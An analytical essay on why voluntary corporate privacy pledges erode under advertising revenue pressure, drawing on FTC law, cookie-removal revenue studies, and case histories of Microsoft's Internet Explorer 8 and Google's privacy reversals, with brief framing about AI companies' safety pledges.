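# Why corporate self-regulation fails when market pressure conflicts with safety: the record of online privacy and what it suggests for AI

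## What self-regulation is and when it is expected to fail

Corporate self-regulation means that companies write, apply and enforce their own rules, individually or through an industry body. Online privacy has been one of its longest tests. From the late 1990s, American internet companies promised to handle personal data responsibly, and the United States government mostly accepted those promises in place of a general privacy law. AI companies now publish promises about the safety of their models, many of which go beyond what the law requires. If internet companies tended not to keep privacy promises that cost them money, that is some reason to expect the same of AI companies, but only to the extent that the two industries are alike.

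The claim that self-regulation fails under market pressure needs clear terms before anyone can test it. A company can let people down without breaking a promise, and it can keep a promise for years because doing so never threatened its business. Market pressure here means the revenue, investment or market position a company expects to lose by keeping a promise, whether because of rivals or its own investors' demands. In online privacy, most of that pressure comes from advertising.

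### Why advertising depends on tracking

Many websites are free to visitors and make their money by selling ads. Advertisers pay according to who is likely to see the ad. A tent maker gains much more from reaching the two hundred newspaper readers who looked at tents last week than from reaching ten thousand at random. The newspaper doesn't know which readers those are, but an advertising network can, because it places ads on the newspaper's site, the camping shop's site and many others.

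Tracking here means recording what a person does across different websites or apps, usually to target advertising. The classic tool is the cookie, a small file that a website or an advertising network stores in a visitor's browser. When a page loads an ad, the browser contacts the network's computers, and the network stores a cookie with an identifying number in it. When the person visits another site that carries the same network's ads, the browser sends the number back and the network adds the visit to its record. DoubleClick, an online advertising company, built profiles from cookies to help websites target their banner ads (Solove and Hartzog, 2014).

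A network can also combine the browsing record with purchases in physical shops or demographic data bought elsewhere. By 2000, according to the legal scholar Ira Rubinstein's *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation*, federal officials had concluded that the profiles were often detailed and revealing, that most people did not know that profiles of them existed, and that targeted ads brought in extra revenue that paid for free content. A company that promises to stop tracking is therefore promising to give up income, and it has to expect that some competitor will not do the same.

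### Pledges, industry codes and law

A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise that no law required a company to make. In 1999, for example, America Online told visitors that it did not give outside companies information about their individual visits, though no general privacy law required it to say so. Self-regulation includes both pledges by single companies and rules that companies adopt together. The Network Advertising Initiative, a group of advertising networks, wrote a code in 2000 that required its members to tell people about profiling and let them opt out of tailored ads.

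Under co-regulation, industry writes or applies the rules and a public authority approves and enforces them. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 has a similar arrangement, in which an industry group may draft its own guidelines if they protect children at least as well as the statute does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, reviews the guidelines after public comment, and a company that follows approved guidelines is treated as complying with the law. Companies have no such role under statutory regulation, where a legislature or agency writes the rule and officials or courts enforce it against everyone it covers. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, for example, gives people rights over their data, including the right to have it deleted, whether or not the company holding the data promised them those rights.

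To classify a new case, it helps to ask who wrote the rule, who can punish a breach and whether the company was free to stay out. The answers can differ between paper and practice. Under the Safe Harbor agreement of 2000, which let American companies receive personal data from Europe, governments negotiated the principles and the FTC could enforce them. Yet the FTC announced its first enforcement action only in 2009, and Rubinstein concludes that monitoring was so weak that the scheme worked more like a voluntary one. Other cases mix legal requirements with company discretion. A 1999 statute requires American banks to send customers a privacy notice, so the notice is not a voluntary pledge, but the statute left banks largely free to decide what data to collect and how to use it, as long as the notice described this.

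### How a promise acquires legal force

In the United States, breaking a public pledge can have legal consequences. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC can treat a broken public promise as deceptive. The FTC still applies the test set out in its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983). Under that test, a company acts deceptively if something it says, leaves out or does would probably mislead a reasonable person in the customer's position and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the customer chooses or does. The FTC does not have to show that any particular person was misled. It also presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business is unlikely to advertise something it thinks customers don't care about.

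A company that writes "we never share your data" and then shares it therefore exposes itself to FTC action, even though it was free to write nothing. Solove and Hartzog found FTC cases over broken promises of confidentiality, anonymity and adequate security, and one against a bankrupt company that tried to sell customer records after promising not to. The FTC still uses this power, and in March 2026 it settled a case against the dating service OkCupid for sharing users' photos and locations contrary to its own privacy policy.

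The penalties are lighter than the rule might suggest. The FTC has no general power to fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It usually negotiates an order in which the company agrees to stop, often with two decades of supervision, and it can seek fines if the company violates the order. Its power to recover money for consumers has shrunk. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), delivered to a Senate committee, says that after the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management* the agency can no longer use the provision it had relied on for most such refunds, and asks Congress to restore the power. Users can do little on their own. Section 5 gives them no right to sue, and when a few tried to enforce privacy policies as contracts, courts mostly dismissed the claims because the users could not show a financial loss.

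Because the deception rule applies to what a company has said, it gives companies an incentive to say less. Solove and Hartzog observe that if a company outside the special privacy statutes had no privacy policy at all, the FTC "would have nothing to enforce". The FTC's *Fair Information Practices in the Electronic Marketplace* (2000), a report to Congress, explained that the agency could pursue firms for departing from their stated practices but in general could not require them to adopt any.

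Vague wording offers some of the same protection. Under its 1983 policy statement, the FTC generally does not pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. A lawyer who wanted only to minimise risk would choose "We care deeply about your privacy", which is hard to prove false, over "We delete your search history after nine months", which one former employee may be able to prove true or false.

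Companies can reduce their legal risk by making vague promises and precise disclaimers, but only to a degree. The FTC looks at the overall impression a company gives, so fine print does not necessarily cure a misleading headline. Over the years the agency has extended its deception rule from explicit promises to implied ones, such as the promise implicit in a privacy setting. It can also act against practices that are unfair but not deceptive. In July 2026 the FTC proposed to apply the deception rule to AI systems that their makers steer away from the accuracy users expect. Even then, a company could change what users reasonably expect with a clear and conspicuous disclosure, according to the law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*.

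### Four ways for a pledge to fail

People who call self-regulation a failure often mean different things. A company may never adopt a pledge, or it may adopt one and break it while the pledge is still in force. It may rewrite the pledge before changing its conduct. Or it may follow the pledge exactly without protecting anyone.

The deception rule was made for broken promises and fits the other failures poorly. A company that says nothing about its practices ordinarily misleads no one. It can also rewrite its policy without leaving a false statement in place, if the new terms apply only to data collected afterward. Applying them to data collected under the old terms is riskier, since Solove and Hartzog list retroactive policy changes among the practices that the FTC has treated as unfair.

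Failure is hardest to see when a company keeps its pledge to the letter without achieving the pledge's purpose, because every audit will come out clean. A company may, for example, promise to inform people about its data practices and do so accurately on a page that almost nobody opens. The privacy scholar Fred Cate argued against strict consent requirements for companies, citing several studies in which consumers ignored privacy notices whatever their form. The finding counts equally against pledges that consist of notices. Such pledges may even do harm. Commissioner Thomas Leary, in his statement on *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), warned that the mere mention of privacy on a website could lead people to think they were well protected.

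The distinction affects how to count failures. Counting only broken promises makes self-regulation look better than it was, because it leaves out the companies that never joined and those that changed their terms before breaking them. Counting every rewritten policy as a broken promise makes self-regulation look worse than it was, since some companies revise a rule because it was a bad rule.

### The argument, and what would count against it

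The general claim is that a pledge erodes when it is costly to keep, hard to check, cheap to break or rewrite, easy for rivals to stay out of, and no longer backed by a threat of legislation. These are the five conditions. The argument that connects them runs roughly as follows:

1. A company keeps a pledge only as long as it expects keeping it to cost less than dropping it.
2. A pledge that restricts a source of revenue is costly to keep.
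3. If outsiders cannot easily check the pledge, a company that breaks it can expect to escape notice.
4. If penalties are light and the company may reword the pledge whenever it likes, then being noticed costs little either.
5. If rivals can stay out, they pick up the revenue that the company gives up, and the cost of keeping the pledge rises.
6. If legislators no longer threaten to act, keeping the pledge does not buy the company any political relief.
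7. So a pledge that meets all five conditions will tend to erode.

The opening premise, that a company acts by calculating costs, is the one most open to dispute. Some people in companies intend to keep the commitments they sign. Rubinstein draws on the regulatory scholars Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees, who argue that drafting a code together creates an "industrial morality", because somebody inside each firm has to persuade the executives to accept the code and can later hold them to it. This surely happens, but the argument still holds if such convictions usually weaken as the commitments become more expensive to keep or the people who held them leave. Whether they do is an empirical question that reasoning about incentives cannot settle.

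Of the five conditions, the one about checking may deserve more weight than its place in the list suggests. Liao, Thipireddy and Weitzner (2025), in *Data Traceability for Privacy Alignment*, borrow from cryptography the idea of a "covert" adversary, a party that will cheat but can expect honest parties to catch it. They note that in some commercial settings the risk of detection is enough to deter cheating, because being caught would damage the cheater's reputation. If that is right, a pledge that outsiders can check may hold even where the law imposes no fine.

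Rivals can undermine a pledge by refusing to join or by joining and only pretending to comply. Either way, they are free riders, who gain the good reputation or the relief from political pressure that the pledge brings without doing what it requires. The threat of legislation increases this temptation in one respect. The legal scholar Steven Hetcher described avoiding a new law as a collective good for the website industry. Every company benefits when Congress doesn't act, including those that did nothing to prevent a law. The threat can still keep an industry's members to the pledge, but only if they believe that enough defections will lead to a law that binds them all.

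The clearest evidence against the argument would be a costly pledge that a company kept for years with no outside check and no penalty for dropping it. The cost has to be established from evidence other than the outcome, such as revenue figures or what the company told its investors. Otherwise a defender of the argument could reply that any pledge that survived must have cost little, and no case could refute it. Pledges that collapsed although they cost little and were easy to check would also count against the argument, since they would suggest that something other than these conditions caused the failure. And if companies evaded a statute as readily as they had evaded the same rule in voluntary form, the problem would be the rule or the technology rather than the fact that the rule had been voluntary.

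The evidence also overrepresents failures, because broken promises lead to complaints, settlements and news stories, while kept ones leave little record. A long list of scandals is therefore weaker support for the argument than it looks. Comparisons in which one condition changed while the promise stayed the same are stronger evidence.

### The case for self-regulation

Self-regulation can be defended without assuming that companies are virtuous. The engineers who run an advertising system know what data it collects and which restrictions would disable it, while legislators have to learn this second-hand, often from the same engineers. An industry group can also amend a code in months, while a statute written around one technology may stay in force after that technology is obsolete. As late as 1998, the FTC called self-regulation "the least intrusive and most efficient means" of protecting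 privacy in such a fast-changing field. Defenders can also point to legislation that worked badly. Timothy Muris, who became FTC chairman in 2001, cited severe problems with the privacy notices that banks had to send under the 1999 statute, and doubted that Congress could do better with a broader law.

The argument from reputation goes furthest, because on this view market pressure and privacy do not conflict at all. The economists Paul Rubin and Thomas Lenard argued in 2001 that an online marketer's main asset is its reputation with consumers, and they collected examples of companies that had dropped plans for using data after bad publicity. The FTC commissioner Mozelle Thompson saw a similar link between privacy and sales. In *The Privacy & American Business Conference*, a speech from the late 1990s, he told companies that privacy and security were the main reasons people gave for not buying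 online.

When a majority of the FTC asked Congress for a general privacy law in 2000, Commissioner Orson Swindle objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* that his colleagues were abandoning self-regulation despite its continued progress and had not weighed the costs of regulation against its benefits. By 2001 virtually all of the most popular commercial websites had posted privacy notices, though no general federal law required them to. How much credit self-regulation deserves for this is debatable, because the notices spread while the FTC was openly threatening to ask for legislation, and a notice is the easiest privacy measure for a website to adopt.

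Reputation can only protect people from what they can notice. A shopper who hesitates to type in a card number knows which shop to blame if something goes wrong, but has probably never heard of the advertising network that recorded the visit and cannot take their business elsewhere. The legal scholar Jerry Kang wrote that individuals were "largely clueless" about how companies process their information. The reputational argument therefore works well for retailers but rather poorly for advertising networks, and it gets weaker the harder a promise is to check. The speed of self-regulation also has a drawback, because companies can withdraw rules as quickly as they adopt them.

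These arguments do not resolve the concern about cost. Rubinstein, who is critical of purely voluntary codes, judged the debate inconclusive because the economists had neglected consumers' weak position and the harms of commercial surveillance, while the privacy scholars who wanted strict rules had not estimated what those rules would cost, who would pay, or what would happen to free services supported by advertising.

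## What it costs a company to keep a privacy promise

Rubinstein's complaint that privacy scholars had not estimated the cost of strict rules is less fair today, because economists have since obtained sales records from publishers (websites that sell ad space) and from ad exchanges, the automated markets where advertisers bid for each ad space while a page loads. Google has also twice withdrawn tracking data for a random sample of users to see how far ad revenue fell. The estimated losses range from about 4 percent to more than 60 percent of a publisher's ad revenue. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things.

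### What publishers earn from tracking

In 2010 the American advertising industry set up AdChoices, a programme that lets people opt out of ads chosen from their browsing history. Johnson, Shriver and Du (2020), in *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising*, found from an ad exchange's transaction records that ads shown to people who had opted out brought in 52 percent less than ads shown to people who had not. But people who opt out may differ from others in ways that matter to advertisers, and the records cannot fully separate those differences from the effect of losing the tracking data.

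An experiment avoids this problem by picking the users at random. *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* (Ravichandran and Korula, 2019) describes a 96-day experiment by Google, where both worked. An outside company, such as an advertising network, places third-party cookies through someone else's website. Google effectively disabled them for a small share of visitors to sites that sell ads through its Ad Manager service. Among the 500 largest publishers, average revenue from those users fell by 52 percent, and the median publisher lost 64 percent. News sites lost 62 percent on average. A handful of publishers lost less than 10 percent.

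Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti (2019) found a far smaller figure in *Online Tracking and Publishers' Revenues*. They studied one week of sales from May 2016, covering millions of ads on 60 websites owned by one media company. Ads shown to people with a cookie sold for an average of $1.18 per thousand, and ads shown to people without one sold for $0.74, or 37 percent less. But most of the ads without a cookie went to users of Apple's Safari browser, and the two groups also differed in their devices and locations. After adjusting for such differences, they concluded that a cookie raised the publisher's revenue by only about 4 percent, or $0.00008 per ad. They calculated that a site showing four million ads a day would lose about $320 a day without cookies.

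The largest tests came in 2024, when Google was planning to replace third-party cookies in its Chrome browser with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that keep a person's browsing record in the browser and give advertisers only limited information from it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) feared the change would harm competition and oversaw an experiment that outside companies could join. Chrome randomly assigned users to keep their cookies, lose them, or have the Sandbox tools instead. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) compares results from ten testers on the selling side of the ad market. All ten found that publishers earned less per ad when the Sandbox replaced cookies. The median fall was 30 percent, and the range was about 20 to 50 percent.

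Google (2024) also reported that without cookies or the Sandbox, publishers' revenue from automated ad sales fell by 34 percent on Ad Manager and by 21 percent on AdSense, another of its services for publishers. With the Sandbox, revenue fell by 20 and 18 percent. Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi (2025) found less benefit from the Sandbox in *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, which followed more than 200 million ad impressions (single showings of an ad) across more than 5,000 publishers. Removing cookies cut revenue by 29.1 percent, and the Sandbox recovered only 4.2 percent of that loss, partly because its ads loaded slowly and some never appeared.

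Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* reports that the published version of that study found a higher loss, about 35 percent overall and 66 percent in the European Union. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation, which has a stake in the answer, helped pay for the research. That is a reason for some caution, though Google and the CMA, rather than the researchers, controlled who lost their cookies.

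Websites did not widely adopt the replacements either. For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) crawled the 10,000 most popular sites every week in the months before Google retired most of the tools. Only a handful of companies used most of these tools, while 75 percent of sites still used the older kind of third-party cookie.

### Why the estimates differ

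Some of the studies measure the price of an ad and others measure total ad revenue. If an ad sells for 30 percent less and the site also sells fewer ads, its ad revenue falls by more than 30 percent. Three of the CMA's testers reported total revenue from advertising companies, which fell by 43, 58 and 74 percent, much more than the median fall in revenue per ad.

A second difference is whose revenue the researchers counted. Several intermediaries between the advertiser and the publisher take a share of the money. According to the digital-rights group EFF, staff at the *Guardian* bought ads in their own newspaper in 2016 and found that as little as 30 percent of what they spent reached the paper. Marotta and colleagues suggested that advertisers might be paying a large premium for tracked ads, with little of it reaching publishers. That would explain a small percentage difference in publishers'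 revenue only if intermediaries keep a bigger share of the price of tracked ads than of untracked ones. If they keep the same share of both, removing tracking reduces the publisher's income by the same percentage as the advertiser's spending, though by fewer dollars.

The statistical adjustments probably matter more. When Marotta and colleagues estimated revenue with and without a cookie, they held constant which advertiser had won the auction and the reserve price, the lowest bid the seller would accept. But cookies may earn publishers money by attracting advertisers who pay more, such as a shop whose tents the reader looked at last week. Comparing ads from the same advertiser leaves out that part of the gain. Ravichandran and Korula similarly objected, in general terms, that some of the variables such studies control for may themselves depend on cookies. The 4 percent estimate also depends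 somewhat on the method. Marotta and colleagues' adjusted averages, $1.02 with a cookie and $0.93 without, are about 9 percent apart, while the 4 percent figure comes from a version of the model that uses the logarithm of revenue.

Tracking may also be worth less than advertisers' enthusiasm suggests. Laub, Miller and Skiera (2022) studied 42 million ad impressions from 111 publishers in *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*. They point out that tracking lets advertisers target very narrow groups of people, so few advertisers may compete for each group and the price can fall. Most research nevertheless finds that identifying the user doubles or triples ad revenue, according to Johnson's slide presentation *The Economics of PEAT*, which lists Laub and colleagues and Marotta and colleagues as the exceptions.

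The two Google experiments differ because the later one left more information in place. In 2019 Google switched off personalised ads for the test group, whereas in 2024 publishers could still use their own data about their readers. Both experiments removed cookies for only a small share of users, so an advertiser who thought an untracked reader was worth less could spend the same money on a tracked one. This weakness makes untracked readers look less valuable than they would be if everyone were untracked. Ravichandran and Korula mention that advertisers might move their budgets off the web altogether if everyone were untracked, which would have the opposite effect.

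The experiments are better evidence than the 4 percent estimate of what one company loses by giving up tracking while its competitors continue. A typical publisher in 2024 would probably have lost between a fifth and a half of its automated ad revenue, which is a lot for a business to give up voluntarily.

The same promise would cost other companies much less, or more. The CMA reports that losing third-party cookies would have cost Google's search advertising between 0 and 10 percent of its revenue and YouTube between 10 and 20 percent. Advertisers' spending through three outside testers fell by 42, 60 and 67 percent, compared with 14 percent on one of Google's own ad-buying platforms. Companies that specialise in retargeting (showing people ads for things they have already looked at) tended to do worst. One of them, Criteo, reported that publishers would lose 60 percent of their ad revenue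 under the Sandbox, according to the trade publication Digiday.

The cost also depends heavily on whether people are tracked by default. Johnson and colleagues found that only 0.23 percent of American ad impressions went to people who had opted out through AdChoices. If each of those ads earned 52 percent less, the programme cost the industry roughly 0.12 percent of its revenue from American impressions. A promise to track only people who agree could have cost hundreds of times as much as this promise not to track people who object.

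### When breaking a promise pays

A company that cares only about money keeps a promise when

C < p × F + R

Here C is the income the company gives up by keeping the promise, p is the chance that somebody detects a breach, F is the penalty that follows detection, and R is the business the company expects to lose through damage to its reputation. R also depends on p, because customers cannot punish a breach they never hear about.

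Suppose an advertising network has promised not to combine people's browsing records with their shopping records. Combining them would bring in $40 million a year (all figures here are invented). The network estimates a 10 percent chance of being caught, which would lead to a $50 million penalty and $80 million in lost business. The expected cost of breaking the promise is therefore $13 million, made up of $5 million in penalties and $8 million in lost business. Because this is less than the $40 million it would give up by keeping the promise, the network breaks it.

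A legislature that changed only the penalty would have to raise it from $50 million to $320 million to reverse that decision. If the penalty stayed the same, a 31 percent chance of detection would be enough, because better detection raises both the expected penalty and the expected loss of business. This is another reason to give extra weight to the condition about checking.

For American companies the penalty is often smaller than in the example. The FTC generally cannot fine a first offender, so F is mainly legal fees and the burden of complying with an order. Applying the rule also requires knowing p, which nobody really does. The penalty may come years after the company has booked this quarter's revenue from the broken promise, when the manager responsible has left.

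### How a rival changes the calculation

C depends on what competitors do, although we have treated it as fixed so far. Suppose two advertising networks, A and B, have both promised not to track people. The table shows each network's yearly profit in millions of dollars, again with invented figures.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its promise | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 13 |
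| A breaks its promise | A earns 13, B earns 3 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If B keeps its promise, A earns 13 by breaking its own and 10 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A earns 8 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. A therefore earns more by breaking its promise whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both networks break their promises and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept them. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

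Privacy-minded customers can change the outcome if enough of them leave. Suppose a network caught tracking loses $6 million of business. If B keeps its promise, A now earns $7 million by breaking its own, down from $13 million, and $10 million by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A earns $2 million by breaking its own, down from $8 million, and $3 million by keeping it. A therefore does better by keeping its promise in both cases. If the loss is only $4 million, each network does better by keeping its promise only if the other does too, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A would earn $10 million by keeping its promise rather than $9 million by breaking it if B kept its own, but $3 million rather than $4 million if B did not.

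Repeated dealings can have a similar effect even if no customers leave. Suppose B keeps its promise until A breaks its own, then breaks it for good. A gains 3 in the first year by breaking its promise and loses 2 in every year after that. A therefore does better by keeping its promise if it values a dollar next year at 60 cents or more today. A company that expects to run out of money within the year will value that dollar at less. The arrangement also fails if B cannot tell that A is tracking people.

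This argument assumes that the two networks earn less when both track than when neither does. That is plausible if tracking mostly moves a fixed amount of advertising money between networks, since both then pay for tracking systems and neither gains an advantage. But if tracking attracts new money to web advertising, both might earn 12 by breaking their promises. Neither would then have reason to fear the other's retaliation, so repetition would not help keep the promises in place. Users would lose, but the table does not include their interests. The cookie experiments cannot show which version is closer to the truth, because advertisers could always move their money to users who still had cookies.

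### Internet Explorer 8

Within a company, the people who want to make a privacy promise may work in a different department from those who would lose money by it. *Microsoft Quashed Effort to Boost Online Privacy* (Wingfield, 2010), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reconstructs a dispute between two such groups at Microsoft. In early 2008 the team planning Internet Explorer 8 wanted the browser to block tracking automatically. It would note where each picture, video or piece of text on a page came from and block any outside source that turned up on more than ten of the sites a person visited. The planners reasoned that any source so widespread was probably a tracker. They also meant to design the set-up process so that most people would use the protection.

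Internet Explorer was losing market share, and its planners thought strong privacy features would set it apart. Its share had once exceeded 95 percent, but by May 2008 it had fallen to 76 percent, while Firefox's had passed 18 percent. However, Microsoft had paid more than $6 billion for the online advertising firm aQuantive in 2007. Brian McAndrews, who had run aQuantive and was now a senior vice president at Microsoft, complained that the plan would disrupt sales of web ads by Microsoft and other companies.

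Executives from the advertising side then told outside trade groups about the plan. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, assigned two senior executives to help mediate, and they held a four-hour meeting where the trade groups could object. Randall Rothenberg of the Interactive Advertising Bureau was especially troubled that the protection might be on by default. A former Microsoft executive recalled that some executives also feared the plan would jeopardize the advertising groups' support, which Microsoft wanted in opposing a proposed deal between Google and Yahoo.

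In August 2008, Microsoft published details of the new features, and Calo (2008) commended the company in *Microsoft Takes InPrivate Public* for advancing privacy. But when Microsoft released the browser in March 2009, the tracking protection was off by default, and it turned off again whenever the user closed the browser. Microsoft had also dropped a feature that would have let people automatically block suspected trackers using lists compiled by privacy groups.

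Wingfield relied partly on unnamed insiders, but Microsoft did not deny the dispute. Its general counsel, Brad Smith, said the company had weighed both sides and worried about the effect on free websites that depend on advertising. Peter Cullen, its chief privacy strategist, thought the outsiders' input had improved the browser. Microsoft's chief privacy officer, Brendon Lynch, later wrote that Internet Explorer was still the only browser to offer this kind of filtering, which could be true even if most users had never heard of it.

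Microsoft had never promised to block tracking by default, so it broke no public promise, and the case belongs with the pledges that companies never make. It gives some support to the condition about cost, because the executives who objected cited lost advertising. In 2010, Apple's Safari was the only major browser that blocked all third-party cookies by default, and Apple was only just entering the advertising business. Two companies are a small sample, though, and Apple may have differed from Microsoft in other ways that mattered.

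### Whether customers pay for privacy

The planners of Internet Explorer 8 were betting that customers would reward privacy. If customers do, a company that loses advertising revenue by keeping a privacy promise may earn the money back elsewhere, and C is smaller than the cookie studies imply.

Some customers will pay for privacy, according to experimental evidence. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior*, Tsai, Egelman and colleagues (2011) had people shop online for batteries, an ordinary purchase, and sex toys, a sensitive one. Shoppers whose search engine showed a privacy rating beside each shop tended to buy from the shops that protected their data better, and some paid more to do so. Shoppers without the ratings had no quick way to compare the shops' privacy and mostly went by price.

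Ordinary online shopping resembles the version without ratings. Suppose one shop sells an item for $15.00 and another sells it for $15.50 because it spends 50 cents per order on protecting customers' data. A shopper who would happily pay 50 cents for privacy sees only the higher price. The careful shop can advertise its protection, but the careless one can make the same claim without spending the 50 cents, and the shopper can't tell which claim is true. The careful shop therefore loses the sale to a customer who wanted what it offered. Economists call this the problem of hidden quality, and the usual result is that sellers stop providing the quality that buyers cannot see.

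The low uptake of AdChoices fits this explanation, but it could also mean that people say they value privacy and do not care enough to act. The two explanations are hard to separate because opting out requires noticing a small icon, clicking it and finding the right page. Tsai and colleagues showed that behaviour changes when acting on a preference takes no effort. But their evidence concerns retailers, and an advertising network's customers are advertisers, who are paying for the tracking.

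The amount at stake for any one person is small. In *Economic consequences of online tracking restrictions*, Miller and Skiera (2024) followed the cookies of 54,127 users and found that the average cookie lasted 279 days and was worth €2.52 to publishers. Few people will study a website's data practices to deny it €2.52, but a hundred million such cookies are worth about €250 million.

### Web encryption as a cheap protection

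If cost erodes privacy protections, protections that don't reduce revenue should spread without a law. Web encryption is a reasonable test of this. HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a website and its visitors, so neither someone on the same café Wi-Fi nor the visitor's internet provider can read the pages. The website and the advertising networks whose ads it carries still receive everything, so encryption doesn't reduce the data available for targeting ads.

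In 2014 Google began to give encrypted sites a slight advantage in its search rankings, and the following year the nonprofit Let's Encrypt started issuing free certificates, which sites need for encryption. In 2018 Chrome began to label unencrypted pages as "not secure". By the early 2020s the great majority of pages that people opened in Chrome were encrypted, although no general American law required it. Sites had to do engineering work to make the change, and some early adopters lost ad revenue for a time because not every advertising network could deliver ads over an encrypted connection. That loss ended once the networks upgraded, whereas a company that promises not to track its users loses revenue for as long as it keeps the promise.

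Some companies stood to gain from protecting privacy. Johnson lists restricting a rival's ability to process data as one reason for a firm to adopt costly privacy technology. Encryption hid the contents of web pages from internet providers, some of which wanted to sell advertising themselves, but Google could still see those contents.

Encryption had more in its favour than low cost. Browsers show whether a site uses it, so a company could hardly pretend to have adopted it, and the maker of the most popular browser was pressing slower sites to adopt it. Encryption might have spread more slowly if it had been just as cheap but visitors couldn't see it.

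## How companies rewrote their own privacy promises

Once a website has encrypted its pages, it gains nothing by switching the encryption off. A promise not to track people is more tempting to drop, and a company can usually withdraw it by editing a web page. Promises that one company made alone are the clearest test of whether companies do this, because the company could change them without anyone else's agreement.

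### Google and DoubleClick's browsing records

When Google bought DoubleClick in 2007, it acquired records of what people did across much of the web, and it already knew many of those people's names from Gmail. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said privacy would be the "number one priority" in any new advertising product. For nearly a decade, Google kept DoubleClick's records separate by default from the names and other details in people's Google accounts, according to ProPublica's *Google Has Quietly Dropped Ban on Personally Identifiable Web Tracking*. Google left DoubleClick's records out even when it began sharing data among its other services in 2012.

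In the summer of 2016, Google replaced the promise in its privacy policy with a statement that it "may" combine the two. It turned the combination on by default for new accounts. Existing users had to agree first, through a message with a title such as "Some new features for your Google account". Hardly anyone noticed what the message meant. Wired told its readers that the change gave them finer control over ads, and ProPublica didn't report it until October.

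A Google spokeswoman, Andrea Faville, attributed the change to the spread of smartphones and called it "100% optional". The change also had clear commercial value. Someone who looks at tents on a phone and buys one on a laptop appears in cookie records as two people, but a Google account links the two devices. Facebook had begun tracking its users by name across other websites two years earlier, so Google was catching up with a rival, though Faville did not give that as the reason.

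Australia's consumer regulator sued Google over the message in 2020, arguing that it misled people about what they were agreeing to. The Federal Court dismissed the case in December 2022, finding that Google had asked for consent and had not misled anyone. Google had promised to keep the records separate unless a user opted in, so it could combine existing users' records once they agreed, and it had never made that promise to people who joined later.

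### Device fingerprinting

Fingerprinting recognises a device without a cookie. A website or advertising company collects small details, such as the installed fonts, clock settings and browser type, until the combination is unique. Changing all of those details is harder than deleting a cookie. In *Building a more private web*, Schuh (2019), Google's director of Chrome engineering, wrote that fingerprinting "subverts user choice and is wrong". On the same day, Google proposed a technical defence called a privacy budget (Chromium Blog, 2019). Chrome would give a website details about the device until they had narrowed the user down to a group still large enough for anonymity, and would then block further requests.

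Google's own rules prohibited companies that used its advertising platforms from "using device fingerprints", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Google adopts new stance on device fingerprinting* (2025). In December 2024 Google announced that it would drop this prohibition from 16 February 2025. In its notice, *Upcoming February update to the platforms program policies* (2024), Google cited better privacy technology and the growth of advertising on televisions and games consoles, where cookies are of little use. It also argued that IP addresses, which identify internet connections and are a main component of many fingerprints, were "already commonly used in the broader ads ecosystem", as quoted by BGR, in effect saying that its rule forbade what competitors were already doing.

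Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), bluntly criticised the change. In *Our response to Google's policy change on fingerprinting*, its executive director of regulatory risk, Almond (2024), called the change "irresponsible" and quoted Google's own words from 2019 against the company. Google's new contract with advertisers did not change British law, and Almond pointed out that companies using fingerprints in Britain still had to be open about it and get consent where the law required it.

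This was a reversal, but it is harder to call it a broken promise. Google had condemned fingerprinting and said it was working to prevent it, but had never promised to ban it for good. Google's *Platforms program policies* still require advertisers to disclose what they collect and to get a user's opt-in consent before using Google's products to attach a name to anonymous data. Outsiders can hardly check whether thousands of advertisers follow these rules.

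### Third-party cookies in Chrome

In January 2020 Google announced that it intended to end support for third-party cookies in Chrome within two years. Other browsers, including Safari, were already restricting them, but Chrome was by far the most popular. Chromium Blog's *Building a more private web* (2020) made the plan conditional on the Privacy Sandbox meeting the needs of users, publishers and advertisers, and on Google finding ways to stop companies from getting around the change.

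Google then moved the date three times. In June 2021 it postponed the change to late 2023, to give publishers, advertisers and regulators more time, according to the law firm Hunton's *Google Delays Phase-Out of Third-Party Cookies*. A year later it chose the second half of 2024, because developers wanted more time to test the tools. In April 2024 it moved the date to early 2025, citing conflicting feedback and the CMA's need to review the test results in its *Update on the plan for phase-out of third-party cookies on Chrome* (2024). That July, Google gave up removing the cookies itself and said it would ask each user to choose. In April 2025 it dropped the planned prompt as well, leaving third-party cookies on unless people found the setting that blocked them.

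Google went back on its word, but the CMA was also involved. Google's competitors relied mainly on third-party cookies to recognise people across sites. Google could still recognise many people through its own services, so removing the cookies would have hurt competitors more than it hurt Google. The CMA (2025) was also worried that moving parts of the ad market into Chrome would let Google favour its own advertising business where nobody could see. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding commitments from Google to consult outsiders, avoid discriminating against rivals and involve both the CMA and the ICO in designing the Sandbox. The CMA also had a say in the timing. The trade body IAB UK's *Q1 2024* quotes it as having "agreed with Google" that the 2024 delay was necessary.

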